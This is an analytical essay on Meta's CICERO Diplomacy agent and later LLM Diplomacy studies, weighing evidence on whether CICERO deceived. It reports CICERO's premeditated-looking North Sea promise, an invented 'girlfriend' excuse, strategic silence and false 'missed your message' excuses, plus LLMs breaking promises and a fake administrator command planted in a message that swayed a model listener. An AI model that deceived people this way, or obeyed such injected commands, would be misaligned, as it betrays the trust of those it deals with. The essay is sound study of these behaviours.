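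These suspicions are a bad guide to actual lies. In messages between people, where senders labeled their own lies, recipients caught five of the 45. If they had assigned their 162 suspicions at random, they would have caught about three. Players did somewhat better in the four games that the experts checked. They suspected five of the 12 received messages that the experts considered lies, but also 284 others.

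Players marked a message when they received it, before anyone revealed their orders. Their marks reflect how the message read, what the sender had done on earlier turns, and what they expected of a machine, because they couldn't yet know whether the sender would keep that particular promise.

Errors in CICERO's messages probably explain a good deal of this. Brown and colleagues report that its dialogue model often contradicted its own earlier conversations, described moves that had never happened and discussed impossible plans. Experts labeled about a quarter of a sample of 1,810 messages from 11 development games as nonsense. Some such messages still got past the finished system's filters. Recipients could label a message only as truth or lie, so a player who was told that France had moved to Belgium when it hadn't had little reason to choose "truth".

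Some of the 1,005 suspicions may therefore have been correct because the message was false, even though CICERO gained nothing by it and broke no commitment. A statement about the past can't break a commitment. The players' impression and the detector's low count are compatible on this point, because an opponent can make false statements and still give the orders it announced.

Prejudice may account for another part of the suspicion. The players knew that machines were present, were losing to them, and lied to them at more than twice the rate they lied to people. Someone who feels free to lie to an opponent may expect to be lied to in return. The published data don't show how much of the suspicion came from prejudice.

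### Who was more honest

The result that people broke more commitments per message depends on the detector making similar errors for people and for CICERO. If half of all its hits were real, as in the expert check, the two rates per message would be equal if a third of people's 98 hits and two thirds of CICERO's 130 were real, which would be a large imbalance. The rates per seat would be equal with a much smaller imbalance, if 49 percent of people's hits and 53 percent of CICERO's were real.

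The detector's errors could overcount or undercount people's broken promises and lies. If people often answered CICERO's proposals with a bare "Sure", they would have triggered more false alarms from invented moves. But people also settle plans over long exchanges and lie about alliances, and the detector misses both. The researchers could find out which effect is stronger by splitting the expert check by sender, since they already have the labels.

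Markus Zijlstra noticed that CICERO went silent when it was about to harm a player, which may also partly explain its low count. Saying nothing breaks no commitment, but it leaves an ally no better prepared for the attack than a lie would.

These games don't allow a comparison of lying in the strict sense, because only people labeled the messages they sent. The nearest equivalent for CICERO would be a message that contradicts its plan when it is sent. In the Science paper, experts rated 7 percent of unfiltered messages as inconsistent with the plan. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the filter for such contradictions caught 65 percent of them in a separate test and discarded 24 percent of all messages. These figures suggest that about 3 percent of the messages CICERO sent contradicted its plan. The estimate is rough because the raters had picked interesting positions and other filters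 would have removed some of the bad messages.

People marked 4.3 percent of their messages as lies, which is not very different from CICERO's rate of broken commitments. The human lies had a purpose, though, while many of CICERO's contradictions were probably errors. Jonathan May made a stronger claim when he told USC Viterbi that what CICERO says is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". If that were generally true, the detector should have found many more broken commitments than it did, even allowing for the messages that promise nothing.

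The evidence suggests that CICERO kept its word about as well as the people it played against, and perhaps somewhat better, but it doesn't support the claim that people are twice as deceptive as CICERO. The players' suspicions aren't good evidence that CICERO broke more promises than they did.

Broken promises also explain little of CICERO's success. The detector found that CICERO broke 53 promises to people, or about 38 after correcting for the detector's errors, which is 0.4 per copy of CICERO per game. Even if each had won CICERO a whole supply center, they would account for only about a seventh of its average lead of 2.7 centers over the human players. People broke 63 promises to CICERO in the same games, so both sides got whatever advantage came from breaking promises. CICERO could have gained more from false friendship and well-timed silence, but the detector can't find either.

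## Whether talk helps other players: CICERO as an adviser, and the record of human games

In all the games described so far, the player sending CICERO's messages also used CICERO's orders, so it is hard to tell how much the messages helped. In a later experiment, the Maryland researchers offered people the messages and the orders separately, as advice. Records of games between people, and recent games between general language models, also give evidence on whether talk helps a Diplomacy player.

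### An adviser that offers words, orders or both

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* describes twelve games in which 41 people, two to five per game, played alongside copies of CICERO. Some were veterans from Diplomacy websites and tournaments, and others were novices from university board game clubs who had never played Diplomacy and didn't know its rules. The games used the same format as the 24 earlier ones.

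The researchers named their adviser PHOLUS, after a centaur, because "centaur chess" is chess played by a person and a computer together. PHOLUS runs CICERO on a player's position and conversations to find out what CICERO would do in the player's place. It can show the player a set of orders, a message with a suggested recipient, or both, and it updates the advice every time the player sends a message.

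On every turn, each player was randomly assigned one of four settings: no advice, message advice, order advice or both. Strong players were as likely as weak ones to get each setting, so a difference between settings can't be due to which players wanted help. Neither the league nor the 24 games included a randomized comparison like this.

The experiment produced 1,070 player turns. The researchers recorded how many supply centers the player gained or lost on each turn, counting a center as gained as soon as a unit moved into it. They then fitted a regression:

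change in centers = a + b(power) + c(turn number) + d(novice or veteran) + e(advice) + error

The term e is the part of the change that goes with the advice setting.

### What the advice was worth

Players gained the most on turns when they had both order and message advice. Order advice alone was associated with a slight gain, and message advice alone with a loss. The coefficient for no advice was about −0.05 centers per turn, which would add up to about −0.7 centers over a game of 14 movement turns.

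One explanation is that CICERO's messages are useful mainly to someone who knows the plan behind them. A player who sees only the suggested message may ask for support into Sweden and then send the fleet somewhere else, which wastes the support. If the player also sees the plan, they can match their orders to their words, as CICERO does.

This would mean that CICERO's language had some value, but that the value depended on good orders. Players with both kinds of advice did better than those with orders alone. If only tactics mattered, the two groups would have done equally well.

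The experiment supports this reading only weakly. The four settings split the 1,070 turns into groups of about 270. If a player gains or loses one center on half of all turns and stays level on the rest, the average change over 270 turns has a standard error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the coefficient for no advice. Turns from the same game are also correlated, so the real uncertainty is larger. But the researchers used regularization, which pulls coefficients toward zero, so the true effects could be bigger than the estimates.

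The negative coefficient for message advice alone doesn't by itself show that players did worse with suggested messages than with no advice, because the coefficient for no advice was also negative. The paper's introduction states that both types of advice improve outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with a negative coefficient for messages alone.

Changing the setting every turn also hides slow effects. A friendly message in the spring may bring support a year later, when the player has a different setting. A player who saw CICERO's orders last turn may still be following the same plan after the advice stops. This probably understates the benefit of talk more than that of orders, because alliances take time to bring results.

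CICERO won eight of the twelve games. If each of the 41 people played once, CICERO held 43 of the 84 seats and would have won about six games if every seat had an equal chance. It exceeded the expected number of wins by less than in the 24 earlier games, even though some of the people in these games were complete beginners. Useful advice could explain the smaller margin, but with only twelve games, so could luck.

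### Why players turned most of the advice down

Players accepted only a small part of what PHOLUS offered.

| | Order advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Players accepted about 190 suggested messages in total. If message advice had a noticeable effect, it must have come from those messages or from what players learned by reading the suggestions they didn't accept.

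These rates understate how much people used the advice. PHOLUS updated its suggestions with every message a player sent, so many of the entries were probably new versions of advice the player had already seen. Players also rewrote suggestions in their own words. When PHOLUS proposed "bounce in Galicia again?", meaning that both sides should move there and block each other, the player sent the same proposal as a full sentence.

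A player also has no reason to accept advice to give an order they already plan to give. At the start of a turn, 80 percent of the novices' orders matched PHOLUS's, and the whole set matched 46 percent of the time. This agreement is high for novices, but many orders may have been obvious, or the novices may have seen the advice before they entered a plan. By the end of the turn, agreement had fallen by about a tenth. The researchers take this to mean that novices didn't follow the advice blindly. It could also mean that other players talked them out of following it, which may have helped or hurt them.

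Advice can help a player who doesn't follow it. One player, as Austria, planned to take Serbia and Greece early, counting on Italy and Russia to cooperate. PHOLUS suggested a more defensive opening. The player combined the two plans, allying with Italy against Turkey but keeping back the unit in Vienna in case Russia attacked.

In another game, a human player sent a more useful message than the one CICERO proposed. Playing as Italy, they had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, PHOLUS suggested an evasive reply that included "I thought you were lying", which would at best have calmed Russia. The player ignored the suggestion and asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw. Turkey did, and Italy held the city.

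In a survey after the games, players said the message advice was useful for quick, simple exchanges but poor for specific plans, and often didn't fit their alliances. Many found the order advice helpful, though it was short-sighted in complicated positions and could be hostile toward a power the player wanted as an ally. The researchers suspect that the advice served CICERO's intentions more than the player's. The experiment therefore tests how well CICERO's messages work for someone with different aims, and they may work better for CICERO itself.

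The claim that advice let novices compete with veterans rests on five games. Only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centers than they started with. But a power starts with three or four centers and finishes with 4.9 on average, so a novice could gain centers with a roughly average result. The settings also changed every turn, so no group of novices played whole games without help.

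### Eight kinds of message in 4,000 human games

Records of human games offer far more data, but without random assignment. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy. It used a language model to label each message with up to eight negotiating tactics. In a test on 128 messages, the model's labels agreed moderately well with those of three experts.

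For every game year, the researchers compared the tactics each player used with the change in that player's supply centers. The middle column below gives the correlation between using a tactic at all and gaining centers. The last column comes from a regression that uses the count of each tactic and controls for the number of sentences and words the player wrote.

| Kind of message | Correlation with gains | Coefficient allowing for volume |
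|---|---|---|
| Talk about moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Information about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologies | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliments | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight correlations are positive, and with so much data none is likely to be due to chance, but they are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so talk about moves accounts for less than 6 percent of the variation in gains, and personal thoughts for less than 2 percent.

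Li and colleagues also trained standard models to predict from the messages whether a player would gain centers. The models were right about 61 percent of the time, which the paper compares with a baseline of 50 percent. But the precision and recall it reports imply that players gained centers in about 46 percent of cases, so always guessing "no gain" would be right about 54 percent of the time. The messages therefore improved the prediction by about seven percentage points.

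### Players who are ahead have more to talk about

A power's messages and its gains both grow from its position on the board, so the link between them doesn't show that talking wins centers. A player with ten units has ten orders to discuss and several neighbors who care about them, while a player with one unit has little to offer anyone. The larger power also has more force to take further centers. The effect of position would explain why even compliments and apologies are associated with gains.

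Gains can also cause apologies. An apology here means regret about a past move, and players often apologize because they have just taken something. If Germany moves into an English center in the spring and apologizes before the fall turn, the apology and the gain fall in the same year.

The regression removes part of this problem. When it controls for the amount of writing, rapport and talk about moves are still associated with gains, apologies and compliments have no visible effect, and the other four become negatively associated with gains. Players may reassure an ally most when both are doing badly, so the negative figures don't show that reassurance or reasoning makes a player lose centers.

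Comparing players in similar positions is more informative. Li and colleagues matched each game's eventual winner with a randomly chosen loser and compared them at equal numbers of centers, so having more units can't explain the differences between them. At five centers, winners used about 20 negotiating tactics and losers used 12.5. At six, winners used about 18 and losers used 11. The differences were also statistically significant at four, seven and eight centers.

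Skill could still explain why players who write more do better. Meta's researchers had noticed that the best players on webDiplomacy write far more than average, and these players presumably also give better orders. Someone who takes the game seriously will do both. To find out whether the writing itself helps, one would have to make some players write more or differently and see whether they win more.

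Li and colleagues came close to doing this. They trained language models on messages that people had written in successful phases, which made the models' style somewhat closer to that of humans. But they didn't test whether the retrained models played better.

Their examples of successful persuasion resemble CICERO's better moments. In one game, Turkey apologized to Russia for an earlier betrayal, appealed to their shared interest, and proposed a detailed plan for Russia to attack Warsaw and Moscow. Russia ordered both attacks, and Turkey supported the one on Moscow. Nobody recorded what Russia had intended to do before the message, so the example wouldn't count under the persuasion test used in the 24 games.

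### General language models with and without talk

Since 2025, researchers have also used general language models, the kind behind chatbots, to play Diplomacy. These models lack CICERO's separate strategic engine. Researchers can easily rerun the same game with negotiation switched off.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, did this with several models. In one setup, the tested model played Russia, and three other models shared the remaining six powers. The table gives Russia's centers at the end.

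| Model playing Russia | Without negotiation | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 |

The average barely changed, from 11.7 centers to 11.2. Each figure comes from a single game, so most of the differences could be luck. The drop for OpenAI's o1 is probably real, because its count also fell in the three other setups, from 27 centers to 15, from 20 to 10 and from 15 to 4.

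Yao and colleagues suggest that heavy social interaction disrupts o1's planning. But in the games with Russia, 85 percent of o1's move orders succeeded with negotiation and 70 percent without it, which doesn't look like a breakdown in planning. Another explanation is that negotiation let the other powers organize against a strong player. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it turns negotiation on or off for all players at once. It therefore measures how negotiation changes the game as a whole, and provides little evidence of how much difference one player's messages make.

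In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2026), Duffy, Paech and colleagues tested each model by having it play France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Their score adds up the years a player survives, its final number of centers and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest, with averages of 41.2 and 40.6 in the paper's earlier version (2025).

The other players rated their relationship with o3 much more favorably than with Kimi-K2. The researchers wondered whether o3's friendships were holding it back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies, so they ran the same test without messages. o3 led by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points with them (p = 0.79).

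This is only weak evidence that talk reduced o3's lead. The two p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points, so the change in the lead, about 2.5 points, has a standard error of about 2.7 and could easily be chance. A change in the gap between two models also doesn't show whether either gains from talking.

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion more directly by replaying one moment of a game many times. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to change that. The researchers told it which method of persuasion to use and ran 20 trials of each. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had almost no effect. Apologies and lies did better, with lies succeeding 11 percent of the time. A fake administrator's command inserted into the message succeeded 31 percent of the time.

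So wording can strongly affect a language model that reads it. But one small model, Mistral-Small, played all the listeners, and few people would obey a fake command. The researchers also counted it as a success if a listener merely stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. They didn't measure whether this changed any orders or gained Turkey a center.

Play improved most clearly when the researchers changed the instructions about orders. The small models often left their units in place, so the new prompt encouraged them to attack. Devstral-Small, playing France, then won nine games out of ten, up from three, and captured nearly twice as many centers. This fits the tactical explanation, at least for players whose orders were already poor.

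The researchers also measured the share of promises that models broke, a figure missing from the study of CICERO's broken commitments. Across four models, it ranged from 35 to 51 percent. The models broke promises of support most often, at rates of 66 to 76 percent. Some of these were probably mistakes, because the models had trouble writing valid support orders and the count included failures to act. Breaking more promises brought no obvious advantage. Kimi-K2 had the highest rate and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, but their average scores were only about one point apart.

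All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may negotiate much better.

*DipLLM* (Xu et al., 2025) reports that a specially trained language model outperformed CICERO with 1.5 percent as much training data. The games were no-press, so they tested CICERO's orders but not its messages.

### How later papers cite the CICERO finding

The adviser paper summarizes the earlier study as showing that the best Diplomacy programs have a "near-optimal move strategy" while people remain better at communication. Nobody measured how close CICERO's orders in the 24 games were to optimal, though they were good enough to beat these opponents. The claim about communication has better support, since people's suggestions succeeded about twice as often as CICERO's.

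Duffy and colleagues write that the study "reveals" that CICERO's success stems primarily from superior strategy, and infer that "specialized communication training may be less critical than previously thought". The first claim is stronger than what Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded, and it leaves out how uncertain their comparison was. The inference about training doesn't follow from their data.

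CICERO used the same trained dialogue model in all its games against people, so those games can't show how it would have done without that training. The 180 games with altered messages had no human listeners. If anything, the persuasion rates suggest that a program with CICERO's engine could do better than CICERO if it communicated better.

A proper test would keep CICERO's engine and have either its own dialogue model or a general language model not trained for Diplomacy write the messages, in games against people who don't know which one they are facing. None of these papers reports such a test.

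## What the evidence means for the claim that CICERO deceived

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, published in the journal Patterns in May 2024, call CICERO "an expert liar" and discuss it first in their survey of AI systems that have learned to deceive. Their evidence against CICERO comes from individual conversations, while the studies of the 24 games with human players use counts. The two kinds of evidence mostly bear on different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

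### The transcripts

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. A program meets this definition if it regularly behaves in a way that would count as deceptive in a person, whether or not it has beliefs or goals.

In "AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions", Park and colleagues divide an honest commitment into two parts: a player has to mean it when making it, and then has to keep it. They searched the records of CICERO's games for failures of either sort.

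In game 438141, CICERO played France against human players and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, off England's east coast. It then promised to protect England against any invasion there. Once England accepted, CICERO told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before it offered England any protection.

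CICERO also broke an agreement in the same game. It agreed with England that both would keep their units out of a demilitarized zone, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. CICERO finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and Park and colleagues write that its repeated deception helped it win.

In another game CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take some safe gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria.

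The best-known example is a statement unrelated to moves. CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked afterward where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have won the player's trust by making CICERO seem human.

### Meta's position

Park and colleagues contrast these examples with two statements from CICERO's researchers. In the Science paper, Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the paper's lead authors, said in 2022 that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" another player.

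"Largely honest" is a weaker claim than "never". It allows for exceptions, and the paper reports that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, so a handful of transcripts can't refute it. A single real case would refute "never", although people could dispute whether a given case counts as "intentionally" deceiving.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that CICERO is honest because it is designed to write its messages from the orders it plans to give. They say this "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and helps it coordinate, at the risk of telling opponents things they can use against it. A Meta AI page presents honesty as one of CICERO's strengths as a player.

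People lie in Diplomacy, so the researchers had to label the training messages carefully. Suppose a human player wrote "I'm staying out of Belgium" and then attacked Belgium. Labeling that message with the attack would have taught the dialogue model to deny attacks it was planning. The researchers instead used a model that labeled the message with the orders an honest writer would have had in mind, so the dialogue model learned to connect the denial with a plan to stay out.

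Meta used a "truthful" subset of the data to train only the labeling model, although Park and colleagues write that it trained CICERO on that subset. The dialogue model learned from the full set of conversations, including lies, with labels that treated the lies as sincere.

In *AI systems are already deceiving us*, a report for the news agency AFP, Ahmed (2024) gives Meta's reply to the criticism. The company did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions, but it did not quite admit to them either. It called CICERO "purely a research project", said its models had been trained solely to play Diplomacy, and added that it had no plans to use the research in its products. This addressed the worry about what such a program might do outside the game, but did not explain the transcripts.

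### How the design let these messages through

CICERO's planning fixes only its orders for the current turn. For later turns, a separate model fills in the orders that people would be likely to discuss, based on the board and CICERO's conversation with the one player it is messaging. CICERO can therefore discuss one set of future moves with Germany and an incompatible set with England, without either message contradicting its orders for this turn.

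The filter for contradictions has the same limit, because it only checks whether a message makes CICERO's current orders look less likely. A promise to defend England if somebody invades would probably pass, because it specifies no order for this turn and an intent cannot express a condition.

CICERO's setup for fast games added to the problem. Bakhtin and colleagues write in the supplement that each of its six conversations ran independently, and only a message from the player in that conversation could interrupt it. CICERO's messages to one player could therefore lag slightly behind its conversations with the others.

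So CICERO could have made the promise about the North Sea without scheming, but that doesn't make the promise honest. The dialogue model's input includes all of CICERO's conversations, so the agreement with Germany was available when CICERO wrote to England. England formed a false belief that suited France. By the definition Park and colleagues use, this looks like deception.

Park and colleagues' stronger description, that CICERO planned in advance to build a fake alliance, goes beyond their definition of deception. CICERO scored messages only by their effect on the current turn's orders, so it could not plan a false friendship over several turns. The sequence of messages makes an innocent change of plan unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since CICERO could have dropped the attack while talking to England and then returned to it. The intents behind the messages would settle this, but Park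 and colleagues argue from the messages alone.

A change of plan is a more natural explanation for the broken demilitarized zone. A promise binds CICERO only through the small bonus that its engine gives to orders that fit the conversation. Suppose that, given what the players have said, a betrayal is a hundred times less probable than loyal orders. The bonus for loyalty is then

0.003 × ln(100) ≈ 0.014

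CICERO would betray its partner if doing so raised its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points, which is about what an average player gains from an extra quarter of a supply center at the end of the game. At best, its promises were honest forecasts of what it would do, and it dropped them for modest gains.

CICERO's answer to Russia is poor evidence of why it attacked. Bakhtin and colleagues say that CICERO's intents could not control how it explained its own actions. The dialogue model generated the kind of reason people give after a betrayal, and that reason may have had no connection to the engine's calculation.

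The invented girlfriend came from a fault the researchers already knew about. People on webDiplomacy chat about their lives, earlier games and trouble with the website, so the dialogue model made up such details too. To reduce this, the researchers blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but the block list evidently missed the girlfriend. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages from CICERO's first 15 official games against people, the list caught ten.

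The statement was false, and Park and colleagues' definition covers imitating human text as an outcome. But we can learn little about CICERO's strategy from it, because no part of CICERO was designed to win trust with stories about its private life. The more important false belief was that CICERO was a person, and the researchers were responsible for that belief because they had decided not to tell the players.

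### Silence and the excuse that followed

Markus Zijlstra's recollections, which Dharna and colleagues published in 2026, describe less obvious behavior. Zijlstra worked on CICERO, so he has some stake in its reputation, but he also knows the system well, and part of his account is unflattering.

He says CICERO generally didn't lie about its plans, and that this was good strategy because every lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar later. He recalls that the filter rejected every honest message that would have hurt CICERO's plans, so CICERO sent nothing and often got away with claiming later that it had missed the other player's message.

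A message had to get through several stages before CICERO sent it:

1. A scheduling model, trained on human games, decides whether to write to a given player at all. It takes the board and the conversations as input, but not CICERO's plan.
2. The engine supplies an intent, and the dialogue model writes candidate messages from it.
3. Sixteen classifiers discard likely nonsense. Simple rules remove exact repeats, rude language and some very short messages.
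4. The contradiction filter estimates the probability of CICERO's planned orders before and after the message, and discards the message if the probability falls by more than a small threshold. In live games it removed about 19 percent of the messages that the model generated.
5. The value filter takes eight candidates and predicts how the recipient would respond to each. It then calculates CICERO's expected score if CICERO carries out its plan against that response. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1, it drops the worst three and picks one of the other five at random.

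Suppose CICERO is France and plans to take the English Channel this turn. If it writes "I'm moving to the Channel", England will defend, so the message gets a low value. If it writes "I'm staying out of the Channel", the message makes its planned orders look less likely, so the contradiction filter should catch it. CICERO can still make small talk, discuss another part of the board, or send nothing.

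Zijlstra's account doesn't quite fit the published design, because the value filter always leaves five of the eight candidate messages and so can't by itself stop CICERO from sending messages. Meta AI (2022) announced that the filtering step serves to "maximize value", which also overstates the effect of a filter that only removes the worst messages. Zijlstra may be describing the combined effect of all the filters. People seldom announce their attacks, so hostile plans led to unusual intents, and the nonsense classifiers may have discarded many of the resulting messages.

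The scheduling model could also have produced the silence, because people often don't write to a player they are about to attack. The model may also explain why CICERO sometimes ignored an ally who suggested a worse plan than its own. In the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues say that ignoring a player who proposes an undesirable plan can be an advantage.

Whichever part was responsible, the researchers wanted CICERO to be discreet. They compare it to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player who intends to play Rock shouldn't announce it. The value filter assumes that the recipient doesn't know CICERO's plan, and it tends to remove messages that would give the plan away. CICERO's dialogue model learned by imitation, and people designed the filter, but Dharna and colleagues present the silence as something CICERO learned to exploit and group it with strategies that programs discover through reinforcement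 learning.

Park and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the transcripts, that AI systems can "unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when people try to make them honest. The invented girlfriend is a better example of this than CICERO's silence about its plans. Meta's researchers tried to stop CICERO from misstating its current plan but deliberately let it conceal that plan.

The excuse was usually false, because CICERO had received the other player's message and recalculated its orders whenever a message arrived. The excuse might sometimes have been true by accident, since CICERO needed 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message and may not have been able to handle a proposal that came just before the deadline.

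CICERO's filters were unlikely to block the excuse "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time." It mentions no order, so it can't contradict the plan. It is friendly, so it is unlikely to make the recipient more hostile. People write the same thing when they haven't replied for a while, so a classifier would treat it as ordinary human text. CICERO could therefore benefit from the excuse repeatedly without any part of the program having chosen to lie.

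A count of broken commitments doesn't include the silence or the excuse. The formula that Wongkamjan and colleagues used in the 24 games starts with an order that the sender promised to give. A player who goes silent promises nothing, and the excuse is about the past. In a footnote, the researchers mention a related case in which a player breaks a promise and then claims to have typed the wrong order. The formula counts the broken promise but not the lie about it. If CICERO promised nothing, went quiet, attacked and then apologized, the formula would count no broken commitments.

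Human players also make false excuses and withhold information. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues classed 27 of the 842 lies from 12 games between people as false excuses and 24 as withheld information, or about 3 percent each. The true shares could be higher, because the sorting relied on keywords and players could mark only messages they sent, which leaves out information they withheld by staying silent.

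### Three different claims

The claim that CICERO deceived can mean that it sometimes deceived, that it deceived more than people do, or that it won its games by deceiving. Each meaning needs different evidence.

One clear case is enough to show that CICERO sometimes deceived, and the North Sea transcript is a strong candidate. The false excuse is better evidence in one respect, because Zijlstra reports it as a habit that brought CICERO an advantage, while a single transcript could show an accident.

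CICERO rarely broke its commitments, and its messages had little measurable effect in games between copies, but neither fact refutes the claim that it deceived. A lie is still a lie if it is rare or gains nothing. One can resist the claim only by using a stricter definition, under which deceiving someone requires the aim of making them believe something false. The closest thing to such an aim in CICERO's design is the value filter, which favors messages that lead the recipient to act in CICERO's interest, and it mostly worked by leaving things out.

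Showing that CICERO deceived more than people do requires comparable rates for both. Park and colleagues looked for deceptive conversations and found what they call numerous examples, but they don't give a rate or count the lies that people told in the same games, and lying is common in Diplomacy. They never claim that CICERO was worse than its opponents, although the phrase "expert liar" may leave readers with that impression.

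In the 24 games of 2024, people broke commitments at least as often as CICERO did, which counts against the claim that CICERO was more deceptive. But the result doesn't show that CICERO was more honest either, because the detector was unreliable and missed silence, excuses and false friendship on both sides. In a fairer comparison, raters would read complete games without knowing which player was the program, and mark false assurances and excuses by all seven players.

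The claim that deception won CICERO's games depends on how those games would have gone without it. Deception may well have helped in game 438141, if England left itself open because it trusted France. But CICERO's engine could also have produced a big win without lies, as Diplodocus did in games where nobody could talk. Park and colleagues infer deception's effect from CICERO deceiving England and then winning, which fits both explanations.

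Based on the counts from the 24 games, broken promises could account for only a small part of CICERO's lead. That is an average, though, and a single lie could still have decided a particular game. A more definite answer would require estimating how much each lie helped CICERO.

### Putting a price on a lie

*Should I Trust You?* contains most of what such an estimate needs. Its lie detector relies on three quantities, which Wongkamjan and colleagues calculate for each proposal with CICERO's value function. Let i be the player who receives the proposal and j the player who makes it. Their real plans are a_i and a_j, and the orders named in the proposal are p_i and p_j. The expected scores are u_i and u_j. Then

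Bait = u_i(p_i, p_j) − u_i(a_i, p_j)

Switch = u_i(p_i, p_j) − u_i(p_i, a_j)

Edge = u_j(p_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

The bait is what the victim seems to gain by accepting, if the sender keeps its word. The switch is what the victim loses if it accepts and the sender breaks its word. The edge is what the sender gains because the victim accepted.

Suppose England has fleets in Norway and the North Sea, Germany has one in the Skagerrak and Russia has one in Sweden. England plans to support its fleet in Norway with the one in the North Sea. Germany proposes that the fleet in Norway support a German attack on Sweden, which would free the North Sea fleet to sail to the English Channel. But Germany has secretly arranged for Russia to support a German attack on Norway.

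If England keeps to its own plan, the attack on Norway is two against two and fails. If England accepts the proposal, its fleet in Norway has no support and Germany takes the center. The scores in this table are invented, and a whole game is worth 1.

| England's orders | Germany's orders | England's expected score | Germany's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own plan | Sweden, as promised | 0.15 | 0.14 |
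| Proposal | Sweden, as promised | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Proposal | Norway | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Own plan | Norway | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The bait is 0.19 − 0.15 = 0.04, so the offer looks attractive to England. The switch is 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09, so the offer is dangerous. The edge is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06, so Germany gains six percentage points if England is deceived.

The edge equals the value of the lie only if England would otherwise have kept to its own plan. Suppose England already had a 20 percent chance of leaving Norway unguarded in this way, and Germany's message raises that chance to 70 percent. The lie then adds 50 percentage points to the chance, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, or three points.

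Estimates of how many points each lie gained could be added up over many games and compared with CICERO's results. In the league, CICERO's average score was 25.8 percent, 11.5 points above an equal share. If in every game it had told one lie that gained three points, lies would explain about a quarter of that lead, or less than 3 percent if it had told one such lie every ten games.

These estimates would probably be somewhat too high. The value function takes no messages as input, so it has no record of the broken promise. England's lasting distrust would lower Germany's estimated score only as far as one could predict that distrust from the moves. Zijlstra gives such distrust as the reason for CICERO's honesty.

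The benefit of silence could be estimated in much the same way, by predicting the recipient's orders after an honest warning and after no message, then calculating CICERO's score against each. The value filter already made a similar calculation for candidate messages. The benefit of the excuse is harder to estimate because it is an alliance that survives for several more turns, and CICERO's prediction model tends to overestimate the effect of friendly messages.

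Wongkamjan and colleagues instead aimed to detect lies told by people. On messages between human players, their classifier had a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238.

For comparison, they asked Llama 3.1, a general language model, to judge the same kind of messages. It received the board and the orders CICERO would have predicted for the sender, but not the three quantities. It flagged 45.5 percent of the messages as lies, with a precision of 0.095. Picking messages at random would do almost as well, since 8 percent of the test messages were lies. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which had trained on labeled lies from the same set of games.

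The researchers also ran their classifier on Meta's larger collection of games, which includes some with CICERO. It flagged 1.4 percent of the messages. Reviewers compared the senders' commitments with their final orders and agreed that 72.7 percent of the flagged messages were deceptive. The paper gives no separate figure for CICERO's messages, and it doesn't calculate what the senders gained from any of the lies.

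Nobody appears to have estimated how much CICERO gained from its own deceptions. Meta has released the program's code, so it should be possible to attempt an estimate for the North Sea promise. This would require the board position, France's and Germany's orders, and an estimate of what England would have done if France had promised nothing.
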